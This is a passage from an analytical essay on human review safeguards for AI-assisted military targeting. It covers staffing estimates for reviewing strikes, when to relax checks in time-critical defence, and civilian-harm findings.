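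Talbert reaches a similar conclusion without calculations. He argues that staff have to relax some safeguards in missile defence or against a drone swarm, where a delay of seconds can be fatal, but should keep them for deliberate strikes. However, a rushed staff may describe every target as urgent. A commander could guard against this by setting the categories before the operation, as CSET recommends for using the software in general.

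The review workload is large but not impossible. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Reviewing each target for ten minutes at each of three stages would take about 171 staff hours a day, or 22 people working eight-hour shifts. The actual number needed would be higher, because staff also review targets that are never struck and would have to handle peaks such as the first day, which had 1,000 strikes.

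Checks can also lead people to reject good information, as the veterinary radiologists did when they committed to a judgment first. A staff that learns from planted errors to suspect everything might ignore a correct warning of an ambush. Exercise controllers could test for this by including true but surprising reports and counting how many the staff dismiss.

Taking more care to avoid civilian harm does not always make missions less successful. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. As the rate of civilian harm in special operations missions fell, their success rate rose. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so the study doesn't prove that extra checks made missions more successful. But a missile that hits a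 school could have been used against a military target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the Iran war did not support that view.
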